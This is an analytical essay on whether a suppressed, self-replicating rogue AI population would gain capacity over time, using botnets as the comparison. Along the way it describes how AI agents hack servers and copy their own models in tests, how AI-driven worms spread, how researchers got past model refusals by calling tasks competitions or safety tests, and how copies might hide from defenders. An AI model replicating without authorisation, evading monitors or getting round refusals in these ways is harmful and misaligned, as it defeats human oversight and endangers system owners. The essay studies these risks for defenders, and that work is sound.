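| Traffic per device | Useful work per processor |

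The last row is the loosest match. Traffic adds up, so two cameras sending 5 megabits per second each do as much damage as one sending 10. The work of AI models depends much more on quality. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82%. A better model can more than double the useful work from the same processor. If a model can't do one of the steps, running more copies of it won't get the task done.

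### Why a large botnet can't host a capable model

A machine that runs a language model has to keep the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training, in fast memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates the memory required as follows:

**memory = parameters × 0.54 bytes + working memory for the text + about 2 gigabytes of overhead**

Even when compressed to about a quarter of its usual size, or 0.54 bytes per parameter, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4.3 gigabytes. Cheap cameras and routers typically have tens or hundreds of megabytes of memory. A router with 256 megabytes would need about 17 times as much just to hold the parameters.

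Splitting the model among many routers would not help much. If each router could spare 128 megabytes, 34 of them could hold the 8-billion-parameter model. But a model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, and the computation for each piece would have to pass through all 34 routers in turn. At 30 milliseconds per hop, that takes about a second per piece, before counting the time the routers' slow processors need. Epoch AI notes that models trained to reason at length can average 20,000 pieces per answer, so one answer would take almost six hours. If one router dropped out, the others would have to wait for a replacement. The bots in a flood don't depend on each other, so if one drops out, the attack loses only that bot's traffic.

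The Android TV boxes in the Kimwolf botnet usually have more memory than a camera. A box with 2 gigabytes might hold a model with a billion parameters, but such a model would be poorly suited to long tasks. Kimwolf's two million devices would therefore add almost nothing to the number of capable copies that a rogue AI population could run. A botnet could still earn the population money, since operators have made millions of dollars by selling access to household connections.

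### What can a gaming PC run?

The cheapest machines that can run a capable model are PCs with good graphics cards. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card then sold for under $2,500, could run open-weight models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about 40 billion parameters.

The lag was 6 to 7 months on three measures based on exam-like questions, but 12 months on LM Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. For example, a Tencent model with 4 billion parameters scored 61% on a set of hard science questions in August 2025, slightly above the 60% that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in October 2024. On a broader exam,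 however, the Tencent model scored 52% and Claude scored 77%.

Longer tasks also need more memory. Epoch AI's estimate allows for about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. With answers of 20,000 tokens, working memory grows from 6.6 to about 15 gigabytes, and the largest model that fits on the card shrinks from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Programmers can reduce this memory use, but an AI system that has to look after itself for weeks would have more to keep track of than one answering exam questions.

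Even with these reservations, models that fit on cheap hardware have improved fast. GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% on the science questions in June 2023. Ten months later, Meta released a model with 8 billion parameters that scored 30%. This improvement didn't require users to buy new graphics cards, though Meta had to train the model.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject to the end of October 2026, includes no newer estimate for consumer hardware. The 6-to-12-month figure is therefore more than a year old.

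### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are much too large to run on one gaming card. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, would need at least five RTX 5090s by Epoch AI's method. A rogue population with access to servers could run such models and would not be as far behind the best closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers.

| Models compared with the best closed ones | Lag | Source |
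|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, hacking and other cyber skills, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Models that fit on one gaming card, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |

AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the two GLM models come from the Chinese company Z.ai. The first row gives both 4 and 6 months because Epoch AI treats uncertainty in two ways. For the shorter lag, it counts an open-weight model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer clearly better, and for the longer one, only once the open-weight model scores higher.

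It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up. Epoch AI found that they lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the gap in general ability has widened slightly. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills has narrowed, since an earlier group of open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

Open-weight models probably lag the best closed models by more than the general figure of four months. Epoch AI gives two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for, and the leading companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also considers whether private tests exaggerate the gap, since testers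 often use open-weight models through other companies, which may run them badly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber skills at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

For a rogue AI population that lasts for years, the exact lag between open-weight and closed models matters less than whether it stays constant. If open-weight models remain eight months behind, they improve as fast as the closed ones.

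### How much computing power is there?

The supply of AI chips is growing much faster than household broadband. In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025. It also reports that the computing power manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, while the traffic sent by an average bot took about four years to double.

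Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of raw computing power rose about 1.8-fold. The measure of capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips, so the gain comes from the new hardware, and a rogue population confined to older machines would not get it.

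Prices have fallen even faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This drop would matter a great deal to a population that paid for its computing power. But it's a poor measure of useful work per processor, because it reflects market forces and better chips as well as more efficient models.

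Better software around a model can also greatly increase how much work each processor does. When AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave a model for cyber tasks, the model reached the same success rate with about 13% of the text it had needed before. If each piece of text took the same processor time, one processor could do nearly eight times as much of that work. This gain required skilled effort, so a population would not get it simply by surviving.

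### How much of it could a rogue population reach?

The world's AI chips are the equivalent of the device base, but most of them are outside the vulnerable pool, which contains only the poorly guarded chips that a rogue population could use. A new data centre full of well-guarded chips enlarges the base without adding to that pool. After Mirai, the number of exposed devices in a country was a poor guide to the number of infections, and there is just as little reason to assume that a fixed share of AI chips will be poorly guarded.

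The most detailed survey of poorly guarded AI machines is *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company. SentinelLABS worked with Censys to find computers running Ollama, a program people use to run open-weight models on their own hardware. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 such computers in 130 countries that strangers could reach over the internet, often without a password.

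The cameras that Mirai infected were insecure when people bought them. Ollama is closed to outsiders unless a user changes a setting. The pool of exposed machines therefore depends on the choices of many users, and a manufacturer can't enlarge it by shipping a million insecure products.

As with botnets, the total overstates how many machines are available at one time. About 36% of the computers appeared in the scans only once. A persistent core of 23,000, or 13%, accounted for 76% of all sightings. SentinelLABS identified 5,000 capable and dependable machines with an average uptime of 87%, so about 4,350 of them would be online at any moment. Some of the computers seen only once may be home machines that were counted again under a new address.

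Most of these machines are probably weak compared with a data-centre server. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model formats that SentinelLABS observed were heavily compressed to fit on ordinary hardware. Even if every machine were as powerful as an H100, the persistent core would have only about 0.15% of the world's AI computing power, and all 175,108 machines together would have 1.2%.

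The survey measures something slightly different from the vulnerable pool. A stranger who can query a model on somebody else's computer doesn't necessarily control the computer, and the model isn't a copy of the stranger's own. But the survey leaves out gaming PCs, company servers and cloud accounts that don't run Ollama, so the real pool could be much larger. It also gives a total for the whole period and no growth rate, so it can't show whether the pool is growing as fast as the supply of chips.

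Owners of powerful machines have more reason to protect them than owners of cameras do. A leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a company that loses half its computing power to an intruder will probably notice because its own work slows down. Home PCs are somewhere between company servers and cameras, since a gaming card may sit idle most of the day and its owner might overlook a higher electricity bill.

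PCs have also become harder to hijack since the days of Conficker. The machines that are easiest to hijack therefore mostly can't run a capable model, and many of the machines that can run one are better protected. This is the most important difference between the two pools. Attackers can still get into protected
 PCs, though, because users can be led to install malware themselves, as millions did with 911 S5's.

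### Copies with their own model and agents without one

An AI agent can consist of a small program, some instructions and a file of notes, and send every request to a company that runs the model. A rogue population could therefore consist of self-contained copies, which need capable processors, or of dependent agents, which need very little hardware but must have access to a provider.

A cheap router might be able to run a dependent agent's program, because the model itself runs in the provider's data centre. The machines available to these agents would therefore look much more like a botnet's device base. But adding machines would not let the agents use the model more, because their use would be limited by how many accounts they could keep open and how much use they could pay for.

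Dependent agents most resemble a botnet that gains capacity when households buy faster broadband. If a provider upgrades its model, every agent that uses the model can improve the same day without any change to the agent's own program. Dependent agents can also use the best closed models on sale, while self-contained copies of open-weight models are months behind.

The model provider can cut the agents off, and they can't do anything useful without it. A botnet depends on its command server in a similar way, but the provider is a company that wants to stop the agents. SentinelLABS points out that providers can monitor how customers use their models, detect abuse and end access. However, the provider first has to recognise the agents among its ordinary customers, and a banned agent might find another provider.

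An upgrade can also make a model less useful to a rogue agent, if the provider improves its safeguards at the same time. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts took ten minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past the second's. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse improved much less. Across the models in a public competition, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Better safeguards come from deliberate work by the provider, so an upgrade doesn't necessarily bring them.

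No provider can switch off self-contained copies, because a developer can't recall a model's parameters after publishing them. SentinelLABS compares published models to other software that people can copy, modify and build into systems the developer never sees. Defenders would have to find the machines one at a time. Some are in homes or on small rented servers, where security teams may have no legal authority to act, and SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network for 16 to 19% of the computers it found. But a self-contained copy needs far more hardware than one that relies on a provider, and its model stays the same until something replaces it.

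Some agents would fall between the two kinds, using an open-weight model that another company or a careless stranger is running. The owner could still shut such an agent out, but the agent could look for the same model elsewhere, since SentinelLABS found that three model families dominated the exposed machines everywhere. That uniformity could also help defenders, because a weakness in a common model or format would affect much of the population at once.

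### Can AI models replicate themselves?

Hardware would be useless to a rogue AI population that could not copy itself onto it. AISI tests the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of tasks that covers obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report with the latest results appeared in December 2025 and draws on two years of government-led testing.

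The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were better at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, than at starting copies and keeping them running. The later stages matter most for a suppressed population because it has to replace the copies that defenders remove and keep the rest running.

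To replicate, a model would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing, so a score of 60% doesn't mean it would succeed in 60% of attempts. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The chance could be higher if failed attempts went unnoticed and the model could try again, or lower if one mistake alerted defenders.

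The tasks are also simpler than their real-world versions. AISI ran them in a closed environment and simulated outside services, such as payment companies, where possible. It tested the component skills separately and does not claim that a model with all of them could replicate end to end. The results are more informative when a model fails, because a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate by the routes AISI considered.

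The scores also predate every model released in 2026. By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* had reported complete replication, which goes further than success at separate tasks. But this too happened in tests, where no defenders spent months trying to find and remove the copies.

These results can't settle whether a self-sustaining rogue population existed by late 2026. AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was limited evidence of models replicating themselves outside controlled environments, but that statement is almost a year old, and a test of ability can't show what has happened on the internet since. To confirm such a population, investigators would have to find unauthorised copies and observe them replacing their losses without human help. An agent that escaped and ran for a few days before someone stopped it would not qualify, nor would copies that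 a criminal kept restarting.

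## Would a suppressed rogue AI population gain capacity without new effort?

Suppose investigators confirmed a self-sustaining rogue AI population, and defenders found that they could limit it but not remove it. The argument that it would still become more capable goes like this:

1. Suppression holds the population at a tolerated level.
2. Defenders measure that level in machines or copies, because those are what they can count.
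3. Other people keep building better hardware and publishing better models.
4. The population can use these improvements with no more effort than it already spends on surviving.
5. The improvements add capacity faster than defenders remove machines.
6. The population's capacity therefore rises anyway.

The conclusion follows if the other five statements are true. Botnets are the best available test of those statements, and the evidence from botnets supports some much better than others.

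### Can defenders hold the level steady?

Botnet defenders have not held the number of infected devices steady. Mirai's infections collapsed after their 2016 peak, and Kimwolf's multiplied within months once its operators found a way past home routers. Competition between operators and a limited supply of vulnerable devices probably restrained botnets at least as much as the police did. A rogue AI population that stayed at one level for years would be a better result than botnet defenders have usually achieved.

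As with a botnet, the number of machines a rogue AI population holds depends on how quickly it gains them and how long it keeps them. If it starts capturing twice as many a day, defenders have to find each one in half the time to keep the total constant.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. In the paper's tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if suitable machines were easy to find, the population could grow enormously before anyone noticed the first copy. But few internet-facing servers have processors that can run a capable model, and the paper suggests that finding vulnerable ones among them is probably the main obstacle.

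Defenders could easily mistake this shortage of machines for successful suppression. The shortage would ease as developers fitted capable models onto cheaper processors, and the population could then spread to machines it couldn't use before. Botnets have gained less in this way, because Mirai already ran on very weak devices.

### What would defenders hold constant?

A botnet of constant size gains attack capacity as broadband improves, so the number of machines is a poor guide to what they can do. A count of rogue AI copies could also become a poor guide for defenders, and probably faster.

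The following example is illustrative, and its growth rates are assumptions. The world has one million processors that can run a capable model, and a rogue population occupies 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. The number of processors in the world doubles every year. The useful work that each one can do triples every year, and the same share of the rogue processors is running at any moment. Then:

**yearly growth in capacity = change in the population's share × growth in the world's processors × growth in work per processor**

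The table shows the position after two years. The last column assumes defenders use a fixed share of the world's processors and benefit equally from better models, so their resources grow sixfold a year.

| What defenders hold constant | Rogue processors | Share of the world's processors | Rogue capacity | Rogue capacity relative to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of processors | 1,000 | 0.025% | 9 times larger | a quarter of what it was |
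| Share of processors | 4,000 | 0.1% | 36 times larger | unchanged |
| Capacity | 111 | 0.0028% | unchanged | 1/36 of what it was |

If the population keeps the same number of processors, its capacity rises ninefold in two years, because the work each processor can do triples every year. If it keeps the same share of all processors, it also has four times as many of them after two years, so its capacity rises 36-fold. To hold capacity constant, defenders have to cut the population's share to a sixth of its previous level every year.

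Defenders who kept the population at 1,000 processors could thus accurately report that it had not grown, that it had become nine times as capable, or that it had lost three quarters of its strength relative to the defenders.

If work per processor tripled every year, defenders would have to remove 67% of the rogue processors each year to keep total capacity from growing, compared with the 15% of bots a year that would offset growth in traffic per bot. A population that shrank by 37% a year, as Conficker did, would still gain about 89% in capacity annually (0.63 × 3 = 1.89).

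That result depends on the assumed tripling, which nobody has measured. If work per processor grew by only 50% a year, a constant number of processors would gain 125% in capacity over two years, but a population that shrank as Conficker did would slowly lose capacity. It is therefore unclear whether a shrinking population would gain capacity, but a population of constant size gains from any improvement it can use.

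### Who supplies the improvements?

Households wanted faster broadband for their own reasons, and botnet operators benefited from it. Similarly, developers publish open-weight models for ordinary users, and a rogue AI population could download the same files.

However, only a few companies train the best open-weight models. They have released many improved models so far. If they stopped, self-contained copies could keep using existing models but would have no better ones to download. Stopping these releases would be easier than stopping the growth in bandwidth that helped botnets, because nobody could have stopped broadband improving for hijacked cameras without stopping it for everyone else.

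### Better software on the same machine

The strongest reason to expect a rogue AI population's capacity to grow faster than a botnet's without new effort is that most of an AI system's ability is in its software. The population can replace its model with a better one on hardware it already holds. A hijacked camera may get a faster internet connection or better malware, but its processor never improves.

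*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* shows how much this could matter. The researchers told an AI agent to break into a server through a flawed web application, find the login details, and copy its own model and software there. A run succeeded if the new copy could answer requests. Three open-weight models succeeded on the same hardware, a single Nvidia A100 chip.

| Model | Runs in which it did not refuse | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
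|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

The second model is the direct successor of the first and has the same number of parameters. With so few runs, the difference between 0% and 13% could be chance, but the difference between 0% and 33% almost certainly isn't. A population that kept the same single A100 but replaced the oldest of these models with Qwen3.6-27B would have gained the ability to reproduce.

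Without any suggestion to do so, some agents in the experiment also downloaded a model from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of copying one from their own machine. A rogue population could presumably download a newer model the same way.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how such a program spreads through a whole network. They built a worm that uses an open-weight model from 2025 to plan its attacks, and released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. After a week it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines.

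Only five of the 33 were meant to represent machines with a processor that could run the model. Copies on the others, including small household-type devices, sent their requests to machines that could. A hijacked camera can therefore give a rogue population another place to attack from, but it adds no computing power for the model.

A better model could add capacity, because the model's mistakes limited the worm. The worm gained full control in 44% of its attempts. Two thirds of the failures came from faulty attack code, after the model had chosen a suitable method. If a better model avoided half of those errors, the success rate would rise to about 62%. Guan and colleagues expect this limitation to shrink as models improve at writing code.

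### Can a population avoid Conficker's decline?

Conficker's pool of vulnerable machines shrank because its code could exploit only certain weaknesses, which new versions of Windows didn't have. An AI-driven worm can choose its method for each target. Guan and colleagues' test of such a worm included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the training of the worm's model had ended. The worm gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts.

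The test showed that nobody had to rewrite the worm for each new flaw. Fixing one flaw eventually stopped Conficker, but it would not stop this worm if its targets had others. The researchers had stocked the worm's reference library with published information about the flaws, so the test did not show that it could find new information on the open internet by itself.

The distinction between passive and active growth is less clear for an AI population than for a botnet. When botnet operators learned to exploit a new flaw, their growth was active because a person had found a new method. An AI population that routinely reads security advisories could exploit new flaws by repeating the same process with the same effort. A fair test would be whether it has to spend a larger share of its computing power on finding machines. If it doesn't, the growth is passive in the sense that matters to defenders,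 who can't expect it to end when an operator loses interest.

Patching could still get faster, because developers can use better models to find flaws before attackers do, and companies can use them to install fixes sooner. The test also had no antivirus software or active firewalls, and Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one weakness. The worm would find fewer openings on real networks, so its speed in the test is a poor estimate of how fast it would spread there.

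### Is replacing the model a new effort?

A bot sends more traffic as soon as its household gets a faster line, but a self-contained AI copy improves only if something downloads a new model, installs it and checks that it works. Neither of the two replication papers tested such an upgrade. Their agents copied models to other machines, but none replaced its own model with a better one.

The closest evidence on upgrades comes from the last stages of replication, which require similar skills. Qwen3.6-27B transferred its model to another machine in 27 runs and got it working in 16 of them (59%). Guan and colleagues found that copying both the model and the worm to a machine with a suitable processor succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Upgrades might fail about as often, but a copy with enough disk space could keep the old model until the new one worked, so it would survive a failed upgrade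 and lose only time.

The weakest populations might be unable to upgrade. *RepliBench*, which introduced AISI's replication tests, concluded that the five leading models it tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the separate steps. But a population that could not install a model on a machine would also struggle to replace the copies it lost, so any population able to survive suppression for years would probably have most of the skills it needed to upgrade.

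Once someone had written an upgrade routine, or an agent had worked one out, it could run again for each new model, much as Mirai's scanning kept finding devices without further work by its developers. On this comparison, routine upgrades would count as passive growth, even though each upgrade is an action.

Agents that depend on a company's model wouldn't need the routine to gain capacity if the company upgraded the model behind the same service. The gains could be large. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the same task, and success rose from 6% for the May 2025 model to 81% for the February 2026 model. The Claude agents copied a Qwen model because they had no access to Claude's own parameters. The company could cut off agents that depend on its model, so their growth, though the easiest to obtain, would also be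 the easiest to stop.

### Would the new model continue the old one's work?

A hacked camera does the same things for its operator after its internet connection improves, but a rogue AI that switches to a different model may behave differently. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest open-weight model in the replication tests, refused 62% of the first set of runs, often because it identified the task as unauthorised access. If a rogue population switched to a model like this, it could lose many of its copies because they would refuse such tasks.

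But refusals are an unreliable defence. The same model refused none of the 114 runs against a second target and 78% of those against a third. Researchers could often get past its refusals by describing the task as a competition or a safety test. Fine-tuning can also remove an open-weight model's safety training.

A harder problem is whether the new model would share the population's aims. If a criminal launched the population, its aims may consist of a written prompt. In a test across three continents, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, and the chain reached three new machines in under three hours. A new model could receive the same prompt, so an upgrade would be easy.

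By contrast, an AI system that had escaped to pursue its own aims would have reason not to hand its machines to a stronger model with different aims. Its aims might come from its training and be stored in its parameters, in which case replacing the parameters would remove them. The system could train the stronger model to share its aims, but that would take computing power and skill, and the resulting gain in capacity would be active growth.

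Passive growth therefore looks more likely for a population that follows written instructions, such as one launched by a criminal, than for one that wants to preserve its own aims. A population launched by a criminal is also the kind that most resembles a botnet.

### Fewer machines and more attentive owners

A rogue AI population would have fewer suitable machines than a botnet, and the machines' owners would be more likely to notice it. A Mirai bot could sit idle for weeks and then send traffic for a minute, whereas a rogue AI copy uses the machine's processor whenever it does anything.

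Installing a model also leaves traces. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and would take roughly 16 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second, or more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. Defenders could look for such transfers, unusual use of AI chips and new programs that serve models. Those signs might look normal at a company that regularly works with AI, and although they would be more unusual on a home PC, there may be nobody checking for them.

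Each upgrade requires another transfer, which gives defenders another chance to notice the population. A population that never upgraded would be harder to find, but it would give up most of its passive growth.

A copy that hid by running only eight hours a night would lose two thirds of its capacity. At the growth rate in the example, better models would make up for that loss in one year. Hiding this way reduces capacity only once, so it can delay growth but not stop it. However, defenders might get better at detecting the copy, and it would then have to hide more each year.

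The rarity of suitable machines also makes lost ones harder to replace. Mirai could infect another camera within minutes, whereas a rogue AI population that lost a server might search for a long time before it found another. If the population lost two thirds of its machines each year and replaced none, the work done per processor would have to triple each year just to keep its capacity constant.

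### The 2024 exchange on LessWrong

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, warned that AI systems able to replicate and adapt by themselves could bring the world to a point of no return. In the exchange that followed on the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher who worked on tests of AI agents, took three positions on how far defenders could suppress them:

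- Shutting down every rogue AI operation might be quite hard, even if the world made a concerted effort.
- Defenders could certainly limit the scale of these operations.
- Rogue systems' access to processors would worsen over time, because people would handle the production of more and better chips with increasing care.

Wijk was discussing systems of roughly human ability in a world much like 2024. He did not claim that they could obtain even 5% of the world's AI processors, or that replication alone would let them take over or do significant damage. Together, his positions describe a population that is suppressed but not eradicated. They do not settle what would happen to the capacity of the systems that survive.

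Increasing care would slow the population's growth but might not stop it. Even if perfect controls kept the population from ever obtaining another chip, it would still hold its old machines until they broke or defenders found them. This is the example's case with a constant number of processors, in which capacity still rises ninefold in two years. Controls on new hardware would prevent the 36-fold rise, but to prevent the ninefold rise, defenders would also have to remove the machines the population already had.

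The growth on old machines might slow because a chip's memory limits the size of the models it can run, and because developers may stop adapting new models to older chips. A population confined to the hardware of one year would probably improve quickly at first, as small models got better, and then more slowly. Nobody knows how much ability developers can eventually fit into a model of a given size, so it's hard to say when the slowdown would come.

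Wijk also considered a population that bought or rented its processors, perhaps through intermediaries or fake companies. Its capacity would be limited by money rather than by the number of vulnerable machines. As prices fell, a constant income would buy more useful work each year, so capacity would grow passively. But if the population earned that income from legal online work, competition from ordinary AI services would push down its wages too. Income from theft or fraud would be less exposed to that competition.

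### Defenders' AI improves too

Defenders would have the same better models and far more processors to run them on. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm so that defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses. In the example, a population with a constant number of processors grows ninefold in capacity over two years but falls to a quarter of its former strength relative to defenders.

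This is a good answer where the population has to beat opponents that are also improving. To break into a bank whose staff test its systems with the newest models, the population would have to find a flaw those models had missed. It would also have to overtake well-funded companies to develop better AI than theirs. Wijk thought it would be surprising if the population succeeded against legitimate developers with many more processors, unless regulation or other obstacles slowed those developers down.

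Defenders' resources are a weaker safeguard when defenders don't use them. Guan and colleagues describe two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, that exploited a Windows flaw months after Microsoft released a patch. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both worms had a fixed set of attacks, so harm on that scale required no AI and no improvement after their release. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed, in the case of software flaws, that equal growth in resources can also favour attackers for a time.

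Guan and colleagues add that stolen computing power makes each further infection free for the attacker, while defenders have to pay for protection. The financial difference is real, but it overstates a suppressed population's advantage, because each attack could also reveal it.

The objection fails for harms that need only a fixed amount of capability:

- **Destruction or extortion** at organisations that still run old, unpatched systems. A hospital gains nothing from better defensive AI that it hasn't installed.
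- **Fraud** that needs a believable identity and a modest amount of work, like the false unemployment claims that criminals filed through 911 S5.
- **Floods against small websites**, whose owners may have the same internet connection as ten years ago.
- **Help with a biological or chemical weapon**, if models become able to supply what a malicious group lacks. The group would need that help only once, and defenders' extra computing power would not take the knowledge away again.

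For harms of this kind, the safe size of a population falls as its models improve. Suppose defenders tolerate a population with 1% of the capacity needed to cause such a harm. At the growth rates in the example, that hundredfold margin would last a little over four years if defenders held the population's number of processors constant (ln 100 ÷ ln 3), and about two years and seven months if they held the population's share of processors constant (ln 100 ÷ ln 6).
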